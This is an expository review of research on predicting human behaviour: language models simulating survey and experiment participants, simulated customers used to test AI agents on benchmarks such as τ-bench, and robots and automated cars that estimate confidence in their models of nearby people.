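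A developer who has a model's prediction ranges knows roughly where the model is weak before collecting any human data. Real participants' deviations from the predictions then add the most information where the model gave a narrow range and was still badly wrong.

The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, even in groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate participants in three foreign-policy experiments, first alone and then in discussion groups. The simulations matched the human results in all three individual tasks and matched their direction in five of six group comparisons. The researchers recommend using the simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

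### Where simulated answers go wrong

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, asked 45 models to predict what share of a group chose each answer, using questions from 20 datasets. Their score depends on total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. If 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B, a prediction of 95% and 5% is 0.15 away and an even split is 0.30 away. The prediction is half as far away as the even split, so it scores 50 out of 100. (The benchmark divides by the even split's average distance across the dataset, because the ratio for a single question is undefined when people split evenly.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero, which means an even split was closer than their predictions. Larger models scored higher, so today's models would probably do better.

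Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions that divide people. Hu and colleagues traced this to two opposing effects. Tuned models follow the prompt better, but they also put too much probability on a single answer. People's answers vary most on divisive questions, so we can learn almost nothing from one surprising respondent there. The researchers could identify the failure only because they compared whole distributions of answers.

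Models also had trouble with specific demographic groups, most of all religious and ideological ones. The benchmark tests groups on questions where they differ markedly, so these scores may overstate the difficulty of an ordinary question. In another test, described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 picked the outcomes of published field experiments with about 78% accuracy but did worse on studies of gender or of non-Western settings. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

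An accurate distribution can still come from unrealistic respondents. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, ran eleven tests on nine models. Four tests examine how answers change when researchers repeat, reword or rearrange questions, or ask logically linked ones. Three check whether questionnaire items relate to one another and to outside measures as they do in people. The last four compare answer frequencies, groups and individuals, experimental effects, and the traits underlying the answers. Some results were:

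| Behavior | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated personality item | 73% | 54% (Qwen) to 99% (Gemma), with seven of nine above 73% |
| Same answer to a reworded question | 85% | 90% for Llama 4 Scout, 100% for the other eight |
| Belief falls at some point as hypothetical scientific agreement rises | 48% | 0% |
| Contradictory answers to opposite statements | 8% | 24% for Qwen, 21% for Scout |
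| Change in the first category's share when the options are reversed | −4.4 points | −10.6 for Mistral, −0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, +0.5 for Qwen |

Qwen had the smallest error on answer frequencies in a large personality questionnaire, but in a different one it gave contradictory answers three times as often as people did. On an 11-point immigration scale, people used every position, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. Some failures had nothing to do with human behavior. When the personality item was "Tell the truth", Gemma gave no rating in 478 of 512 requests and asked for a phrase to rate, apparently because it treated the item as an instruction.

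Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 human experiments on classic effects as a benchmark called HumanStudy-Bench. They scored ten models on 45 hypotheses that later human studies support. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size, excluding cases where the human effect was close to zero.

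HumanStudy-Bench also scores, from 0 to 1, how closely simulated and human results agree on whether an effect exists and in which direction. When given no description of the participant, the ten models average 0.54 on social psychology, 0.47 on individual judgment and 0.37 on strategic games. But GPT-5 Nano did best on the games, so a map of one model's competence may be wrong for another.

More detailed prompts improved agreement on some hypotheses and worsened it on others. Telling models to act as human participants noticeably improved agreement on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and worsened it on another 15. Adding a life story to demographic facts improved agreement on 15 and worsened it on 11. Digital twins, which simulate particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views, according to *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026). In the tests by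 Chidichimo and colleagues, giving models a person's earlier survey answers and a summary of their self-description made Gemini's and Claude's predictions of that person more accurate and probably made Mistral's slightly worse.

Training on human data helps more, especially when the predicted experiments resemble those in the training data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On entirely new studies, one model's match with the distribution of human answers improved by 26%. When training included some conditions of a study, the match on its other conditions improved by 71%.

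### Expecting people to be too rational

Several of these errors fit a pattern in which language models predict more rational behavior than people show. Liu, Geng and colleagues first reported it in 2024, in the study of gambles described in the first section. If the pattern is general, developers can expect deviations wherever people reliably depart from logic or from their own interests.

HumanStudy-Bench includes the best-known example. People tend to take a sure option when the outcomes are worded as gains and to gamble when the same outcomes are worded as losses. The simulated participants often preferred the sure option under both wordings, which made them more consistent than people. Most models make similar errors when their answers stay stable under rewording and when they respond to scientific agreement in a perfectly orderly way. More capable models also lean further toward game-theoretic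 answers, as the first section noted. The original number-guessing experiment is one of the four strategic studies on which HumanStudy-Bench's models agreed least with people.

Simulated participants' actions also match their beliefs too closely. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated an experiment on climate attitudes. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with how much work they did to get trees planted. Among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt made the model reason from values to beliefs to behavior. Telling the model to weaken the link between belief and behavior did not reliably improve its predictions of behavior, so excess consistency is only part of the problem.

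Simulated groups can be too competent as well. Shao and colleagues rebuilt an experiment in which five people each know different facts and choose well only if they share them. An AI facilitator led the human groups to mention 2.9 more of the 30 facts. Groups simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned 27.2 facts without a facilitator, so their number could rise by at most 2.8.

Exceptions include Qwen and Scout, which contradicted themselves more often than people did, and Mistral, which overreacted to the order of the options. So "too rational" is a good first guess about where a model will fail, but developers still have to test it for each model. They also can't rely on readers to notice the error, because Liu, Geng and colleagues found that people also assume rationality when they interpret others' choices.

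### What a match with human data establishes

Researchers disagree about how much the successes prove. Li and Ji (April 2026) object to using realistic answers as evidence that a model can estimate treatment effects. Suppose people average 60 points without a message and 64 with it. A simulation that gives 80 and 84 is 20 points off in both groups but gets the 4-point effect right, while one that gives 62 in both groups is only 2 points off but shows no effect.

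They tested whether this happens in practice with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. The three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as two simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. The language models' errors on treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors, roughly 9 points compared with 4. Across countries, accuracy on answers correlated at just 0.10 with accuracy on effects.

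The prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers showed the models six real answers from similar people. But using it increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree planting, that error rose from 8 to 44 points.

Li and Ji used small, older models, and their main experiment concerned only climate change. But the divergence persists in newer models. Chidichimo and colleagues tested how people's ratings of a policy argument depend on who makes it. The average human effect was 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so a forecaster who always predicted zero would have been wrong by 0.52 on average. Grok 4.3 was wrong by 0.23, and Claude Opus 5 was wrong by 1.10, about twice the error of always predicting zero.

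This argument undermines any inference from a SimBench score to skill at predicting interventions, but it doesn't affect the *Nature* study or Vivalt, because both compared predicted effects with real ones. The two newer sets of results may also differ because of the task. Vivalt's models forecast an effect directly, while Chidichimo and colleagues' models acted out individual respondents, mostly with their reasoning mode off. This explanation is only a possibility, because the experiments differed too, but it fits a distinction Recht (2026) draws in *Frontiers in Making up People*. He sees nothing wrong with modeling to forecast a countable outcome such as an election result, but he is baffled by the idea of querying a model instead of measuring what people think.

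Shao and colleagues, writing in November, make a stricter point: even a match on the treatment effect itself may prove nothing. Researchers often declare a match when the 90% confidence interval for the simulation's error lies within a margin δ that they chose beforehand. Let *b* be the human effect and SE its standard error. A forecaster who always answers "no effect" passes this test whenever

|*b*| + 1.645 SE < δ.

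In one experiment, researchers told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. The message changed people's intention to speak out by 0.007 SD, with a standard error of 0.028. The left side is therefore 0.053, below the margin of 0.10, so a prediction of "no effect" passes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed, as did two open models that predicted small effects in the opposite direction. But the message changed people's beliefs about what others think and do by 0.351 SD, and Sonnet predicted only 0.065. Sonnet did correctly predict that the people who had most underestimated this support would change their beliefs most. A developer who looked only at intentions would have put this case inside Sonnet's competence boundary.

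The check removes much of GPT-4's apparent success on the *Nature* archive. With a margin of 0.20 SD, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but "no effect" also passed on 42 of those 58. A simulation that ignored the treatments and was as noisy as GPT-4 would have passed on about 61. The 16 comparisons on which GPT-4 passed and "no effect" failed are better evidence, since the noisy simulation would have produced only 1.6 such results. So GPT-4 did respond to the treatments much as people do, but the 58 passes greatly exaggerate how often it demonstrably got the size of an effect right. Vivalt's results hold up better, because the models' average error is much lower than that of always predicting zero.

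A precise mismatch between predicted and actual participants is enough to show a failure, but a match shows competence only if a forecaster who ignored the treatment would have been wrong. If that forecaster would also have been right, that part of the map should stay blank.

### Leaked results and unreliable human studies

A model might also match people because its training data contained the results. This leakage hides failures, because the model can repeat a published result and still mispredict a similar experiment that nobody has run. The *Nature* study checked for leakage by separately analyzing experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlations remained high.

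Vivalt found that release dates alone are a poor safeguard against models having seen the results, because results had appeared earlier in seminar abstracts, slides, program reports and press coverage. She excluded every paper with a possible disclosure and gave the models no web access. When asked to report any results they remembered, the models named some from the excluded papers and none from the papers she kept. Some plans also included findings from pilot studies, but the models still beat both benchmarks when she removed those papers. GPT-5.1 also beat both benchmarks, even though its knowledge ends in September 2024, more than a year and a half before the papers in the table appeared.

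A model can also recognize a study without recalling its findings. Shao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about the global-warming experiment 20 times. The model recognized the experiment every time but never gave the published figure of 79%.

The 12 experiments in HumanStudy-Bench date from 1946 to 2003 and are famous enough that the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of them. The models still missed or reversed half of the effects. Leakage from training data could explain some of their matches with the human results, but it can't explain these failures, which are therefore stronger evidence of where the models' competence ends.

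A deviation can also be a false alarm because the human study is wrong. Original experiments often report larger effects than later ones. For the framing experiment with gains and losses, HumanStudy-Bench lists a standardized effect of 1.05 in the original and 0.31, 0.52 and 0.97 in later research. For the finding that people offer more money when the recipient can reject the offer, it lists 1.58 in the original and about 0.40, 0.39 and 1.12 in later research. A simulated effect of 0.4 would be less than half the original human effect in both cases, although it agrees with some of the later evidence.

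Inflated effects in the original studies, however, can't explain most of the failures. They would make models appear to underestimate effects, but the models more often overestimated them. Inflation also doesn't explain missing or reversed effects, since Liu, Shang and colleagues scored only hypotheses with later support.

Small samples cause a different problem, because an imprecise human result can neither confirm nor refute a prediction. For 63% of the *Nature* comparisons, no independent prediction, however good, could have passed with a margin of 0.10 SD. Shao and colleagues calculate that a two-group experiment needs about 540 people per group to make a pass possible at that margin.

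### Questions outside the experiments

An experiment of this kind produces both a prediction and a human result for every question it includes, which records of everyday use do not. Researchers can therefore count misses as well as false alarms. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a gamble, to see what makes a model fail.

But someone has to choose the questions, and practical requirements limit the choice. Liu, Shang and colleagues selected 12 studies from about 100 candidates, keeping those with documented materials that they could rebuild without special equipment. Most of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt's procedure produced had no unique numerical result in the finished papers, and about a tenth reached the main analysis. She notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. Rare groups are also hard to check. In one survey experiment, Chidichimo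 and colleagues had enough respondents to check only one of 400 combinations of question and demographic group.

Good results on the chosen questions may not carry over to new ones. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) examined models that predict behavior from written descriptions of experimental tasks. The models relied on accidental patterns in the data, and under new experimental conditions their predictions could become very inaccurate or reverse the true relationship. Standard validation did not reveal the problem.

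SimBench accepts only self-contained multiple-choice questions, so it also cannot show a model's errors in predicting people who ask for clarification, lose patience or give up halfway through a conversation.

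## Simulated users compared with real users of AI agents

Companies serve customers with AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as canceling an order, as well as talk. Developers want to test an agent before customers use it, but hiring people to test every new version is slow and expensive, so they often have a second language model play the customer. Every message from this simulated customer is a prediction of what a person would write, and researchers can check it by giving people the same task.

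*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a company's database. The simulated customer gets instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants to do whichever saves more money and to know both amounts. Company policy allows one return or exchange per order, so the right outcome is to return the bottle. At the end, a program checks that the database is in the only correct final state and that the agent mentioned both amounts.

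In 2024, a retail conversation cost about $0.61, including $0.23 for the simulated customer, so Yao and colleagues could run every retail task more than 40 times. Repetition matters because an agent with a good average may still be unreliable. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was about 25%.

### People in the customer's place

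The wrong-reservation example in the first section comes from τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 human participants with 31 simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent for both.

People gave less information at a time. In one retail task, the agent asked for the customer's name and ZIP code, and for the order number if available. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight. Over all tasks, the differences were large:

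| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Some simulators hedged too much, but UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, expressed certainty more often than people did (10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0%). When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators tended to redirect the agent politely. This comparison is rough because the researchers counted words in all messages, not only those that followed an agent's mistake.

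GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The gap may be wider with real customers, because the researchers kept only the human conversations in which a language model judged that participants had played their role well. In a check of 51 conversations, the screening model rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

Simulators also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it overestimated how human-like the agent was by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Neither the check nor people's judgments are fully reliable, because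 the check can reject a valid alternative solution and people can overlook a wrong entry in the database.

Simulated users are also too courteous outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, all asking for help with planning trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, and promised to follow the advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people. They also wrote nearly five times as much per turn. Their general approach to planning was more realistic, because they usually covered many aspects briefly before going into detail, as people do. This comparison is looser than the one on τ-bench, because the people had a wider range of tasks and assistants than the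 simulated users did.

The human conversations in that study also contained more hallucinations, false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people asking for specifics, such as weather forecasts and web links, that the assistants didn't have. Participants checked their own conversations while other annotators checked the simulated ones, so some of the difference may come from the checking. But if Wang and colleagues are right, tests with simulated users will miss some of an assistant's mistakes, because simulated users seldom ask the questions that expose them.

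### Errors by task and by group

Simulated users can give a nearly accurate average success rate for an agent while underestimating it on some tasks and overestimating it on others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each completed four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with American participants. But across six levels of task difficulty, the gap averaged 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent failed every simulated run but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult ones, it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 39.0% with people.

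Chance probably explains some of the underestimate on the hardest tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs, then used the same results as the simulator's prediction. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put it in the hardest group. Chance is a weaker explanation for the overestimate on moderate tasks. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 retail tasks with the same simulator, so tasks that had scored 60% would be more likely to rise than to fall to 39% in new simulated runs. However, each group contained only three tasks.

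An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. The same agent completed 67.0% of all retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between tests could mistake the difference of almost 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

The standard simulator makes the same prediction for every user on a given task, but the agent's success depended on who was talking to it. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group the researchers recruited in all four countries.

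| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success rates did not differ statistically significantly between countries, but they did between the American groups. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the researchers found only 22 people for the African American Vernacular English group. Giving the simulated user a typical local name and a home city reduced the average gap by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

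### Simulator error and agent error

When an agent does worse with people than in simulation, the simulator may predict users poorly, the agent may handle real users poorly, or both. The air-purifier task from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which a customer named Daiki Johnson wanted to make a return, may show both failures. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote a polite sentence where the human typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", so the simulator predicted the human's message poorly. Both messages gave the same correct name and ZIP code, but the agent found the order immediately after the simulated message, while after the human's it hit an authentication error and asked again. If the terse wording caused this, the agent also failed to handle a real user's message.

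Researchers can isolate the simulator's error by stopping a conversation just before the customer replies and comparing the real reply with the simulated one. They can isolate the agent's error by sending both replies to the same agent many times and checking whether it fails more often on the real one. The repetition is necessary because an agent can respond differently to the same message.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated and real customer replies using 2,790 sales chats between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a verified payment. A simulator read each real conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers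 who eventually paid and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones.

Chen then told the simulator that customers might be uninterested or impatient. The average error fell to about a fifth, but the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, and Chen concludes that better prompting can't fix the problem. However, even a perfect simulator would show such a difference because, without access to the eventual outcome, it would overestimate the interest of people who later leave and underestimate that of people who later buy. The original simulator overestimated the interest of both groups, so it was clearly wrong. With the new prompt, it underestimated buyers' interest, as we would expect from a much better simulator.

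Simulators can also fail by using knowledge that real users lack. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies after a chatbot challenged or endorsed a user's belief. People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. Luna's replies depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that another model judged incorrect, Luna pushed back 58% of the time and people 12%. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, disputed it. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did, but pushed back roughly twice as often. Since both models pushed back more than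 people did, recent simulators are not always too agreeable. The exact percentages are less certain because language models assigned all the labels.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separated technical reasoning from the work of guiding a customer. Agents solved phone problems either by operating the customer's phone themselves or by telling a simulated customer what to do. Having to guide the customer lowered their success rate by about 20 percentage points. Simulator errors can make an agent look worse as well as better, so the agents may not be responsible for the whole drop. The simulated customer had an error rate of 16%, including 6% critical errors. For the older retail tasks, the rates were 40% and 12%. *AURA* (2025) reports that the simulated customer strayed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations.

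Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%. People misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them more often than simulators did. Whether failures caused by the customer count against the agent depends on what the agent is for. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents have to handle customers with a wide range of skills and knowledge. By that standard, an agent that fails whenever a customer is confused has reached the edge of its competence.

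### Which claims still need people

Simulators are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, and Zhou and colleagues recommend them for broad comparisons between models. If a simulator raises every agent's success rate by 10 points, the ranking is still correct. The ranking could be wrong if one agent is much better than another at handling terse or confused customers, because that advantage would not show up in tests with a polite, precise simulator. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues could test this, since each study paired people with only one agent.

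Making simulators sound more human doesn't by itself make their outcomes match those of real users. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used 483 of the human τ-bench conversations, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer, the agent's success rate was 21 points away from that. An existing method for writing realistic personas made the simulated customers harder to tell from people but widened the gap to 34 points. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method narrowed it to 12. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but matched human outcomes less closely.

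A lower success rate for assistants doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which simulators trained on real users' messages lowered assistants' scores and exposed hidden weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues also found that such simulators produced lower success rates than people did, but they attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions.

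Zhou and colleagues advise developers to compare agents widely in simulation, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Developers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. Any claim about how well an agent serves real users needs this check, and Seshadri and colleagues add that the people should come from varied backgrounds. Paid participants are not enough for some claims. Chen points out that a person instructed to book a flight never genuinely decides against it, so only real customers can show how an agent handles people who may walk away.

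## Robots and cars that check their predictions of people

Developers can compare simulated and real customers after the conversations end. A robot that shares a room or a road with people has much less time, because a wrong prediction about where someone is going can cause a collision within seconds. So roboticists have built systems that check their predictions after every step a person takes. A run of deviations counts as evidence that the behavior model doesn't fit this person at this moment, and the robot becomes more cautious until the model fits again.

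### Confidence as a number to estimate

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed such a system for a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The software gives each step the person could take a value, which is higher the more directly the step leads to the person's presumed goal. It assumes that people choose steps with probability

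P(step) = e^(β × value) / Σ e^(β × value),

with the sum taken over all available steps. When β is large, the person almost always takes the best step. When β is zero, every step is equally likely and the values don't matter.

Researchers traditionally call β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, because someone who seems to walk irrationally may be walking around something the drone hasn't detected. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't distinguish unusual aims from irrationality, but the drone can keep its distance without distinguishing them.

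The software starts with a probability for each of several values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. Suppose that β can only be 1 or 0, that the software gives β = 1 a probability of 90%, and that the person can take three steps:

| Step | Value | Probability if β = 1 | Probability if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 2 | 66.5% | 33.3% |
| Sideways | 1 | 24.5% | 33.3% |
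| Away from the goal | 0 | 9.0% | 33.3% |

If the person steps away from the goal, the probability of β = 1 falls to

(0.9 × 0.090) / (0.9 × 0.090 + 0.1 × 0.333) ≈ 71%.

A second step away lowers it to about 40%. As a result, the predicted chance that the next step leads toward the goal drops from 63% at the start to 46%, and the chance that it leads away rises from 11% to 24%. When the forecast extends several steps ahead, these small differences turn a narrow predicted path into a wide area, so the drone has to stay clear of more of the room.

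Confidence in the model falls only when a step has a higher surprisal under the model than the 1.10 nats it would have under random choice. A step away from the goal divides the odds on β = 1 by 3.7 and a step toward it doubles them, so confidence lost after one step away recovers after two steps toward the goal. False alarms are still possible, because a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts will take two steps away in a row about 0.8% of the time.

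The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts older observations, because a model can fit someone well for a while and then stop. The drone rejects any planned position where it calculates more than a 1% chance of a collision.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared a version of the drone that estimated β with two versions that used a fixed value, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions were similarly safe and fast. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance. The two fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to reach their destination. In the third test, people visited two known goals and then walked to one that the drone's model didn't include.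 All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. Since the walks were recordings, these results don't show how people would react to the drone.

A low β shows that something is wrong but not what, because a spill, an unlisted destination and a person pacing while on the phone can all produce the same drop. Keeping a greater distance is a sensible response to all three, but each needs a different repair. A developer could learn more by collecting low-confidence moments from many people and sorting them by place. If most people swerve at the same spot, the map probably lacks an obstacle. If one person wanders and the others don't, the cause is more likely to be human variation.

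### How long detection takes

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest time in which such a system could become 90% sure that its model doesn't fit. They simulated a bookstore where the model expects a person to walk to the door. If the system initially treats β = 1 and β = 0 as equally likely, the shortest detection time ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person starts. In that time, the system makes two to six observations, and a person walking at 0.6 meters per second covers about 0.5 to 1.6 meters.

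Detection is fastest in the open space near the door, where a person can walk directly away from it. In a cramped corner, every step a person can take could lead to the door or somewhere else, so even someone with quite different plans gives little evidence of them at first. Checking for deviations can therefore miss more failures in some places than in others. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots be more cautious around people where failures are harder to detect.

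Detection also takes longer when the software starts with a high probability on β = 1. In the three-step example, the person must take two steps away from the goal before β = 0 reaches 90% if both values start equally likely, but four if β = 1 starts at 90%. The bookstore times are lower limits because they assume that the person takes the most revealing steps.

A related calculation gives the longest time a robot might need to learn which of two known goals a person has. Bajcsy and colleagues used it for an automated car turning left in front of an oncoming car that might go straight or turn. One planner prepared for both possibilities for only a third of a second, then committed to one. When it started out undecided, the two cars overlapped by an average of 0.76 meters at their closest point, which means a collision. A planner that waited for the calculated time before committing kept an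 average gap of 0.55 meters. A planner that prepared for both possibilities throughout kept a gap of 0.73 meters, but its car made less progress toward its destination.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) extended confidence estimates to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how other cars will steer and accelerate. Its predictions are bell curves, and lower confidence makes them wider, up to almost six times the original width. The system uses these curves to work out everywhere the other car could be in the next three seconds, and the automated car brakes if its path crosses that area. Recalculating this area whenever confidence changes would be too slow, so a second neural network learns the areas for many confidence levels in advance. Checking for a collision then takes about 4 milliseconds.

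The researchers tried this on two recorded scenes in which a human driver did something rare. They added a simulated automated car approaching at 21 meters per second (47 mph). The table shows how far the automated car was from the stop line when it detected the danger.

| Human driver's action | Without confidence estimate | With confidence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn from the rightmost lane | 10.5 m, collision | 52.5 m, stops in time |
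| Running a stop sign | 5.8 m, collision | 47.8 m, stops in time |

The car needed 22 meters to stop even with the hardest braking the simulation allowed, so both warnings issued without the confidence estimate came too late.

Trajectron++ uses the movements of nearby cars to predict what each car will do. In the stop-sign scene, other cars near the human driver stayed behind the line, and Nakamura and Bansal conclude that this led the model to wrongly predict that the driver would stay put too. A developer could test that explanation by looking for other scenes in which one car moves off and its neighbors don't.

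Two scenes chosen because they are rare can't show how often the method would brake unnecessarily. The researchers also adjusted the lowest confidence level by hand until both scenes ended safely without too much caution. The assurance in the paper's title is conditional, because the predicted area covers only the middle 7.5% of each bell curve, which at the lowest confidence corresponds to about 41% of the original curve. The area allows for a driver who keeps steering or accelerating at the edge of that range for three seconds, but a driver who swerves or brakes harder could leave it.

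### Pushes that no hypothesis explains

People also correct robots by pushing them. A robot can learn from a push only if it can represent what the person wants. If it can't, its model is misspecified, meaning that none of the explanations available to it is right, so more data can't correct it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), using a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm's software represents what people want as weights on a few features, such as smooth motion, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A standard learning method picks the weights that fit best, even if they fit poorly. Bobu and colleagues estimate β together with the weights. If β is low for every set of weights, none of the robot's hypotheses explains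 what the person did.

The researchers first asked 12 people to guide the arm through the whole movement. They had told each person what to do, so they used those instructions as the ground truth for what the person intended.

| Instruction | Did the software have this feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 people |
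| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights, a correct alarm |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some people also avoided the laptop, and the software confidently inferred that the laptop was their concern, a miss |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Single demonstrations could look poorly explained, as in a false alarm, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

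The false alarm happened because the software's ideal movement took the cup straight down to the table, while most people lowered it gradually. The miss is harder to prevent, because the software can't tell apart two features that usually go together until someone gives a demonstration that separates them. Some people gave such a demonstration by moving away from their bodies while ignoring the laptop, and the software then had low confidence.

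Pushes during a movement require a faster calculation. The software compares the person's actual push, *u*, with *u*\*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It estimates

β = *k* / (2λ(|*u*|² − |*u*\*|²)),

where *k* is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and λ is the weight the model gives to effort. Suppose that the software knows only the distance to the table. Two people push equally hard, with a squared force of 10 in arbitrary units. One pushes almost straight down, and the gentlest equivalent push scores 9. The other twists the cup upright and lowers it slightly in the process, and the gentlest equivalent scores 1. The differences are 1 and 9, so β is nine times lower for the second push. Most of that person's effort went into something that the software has no feature for.

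When 12 more people pushed the robot, β was significantly higher if the software had the relevant feature. Pushes about missing features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would learn the wrong things.

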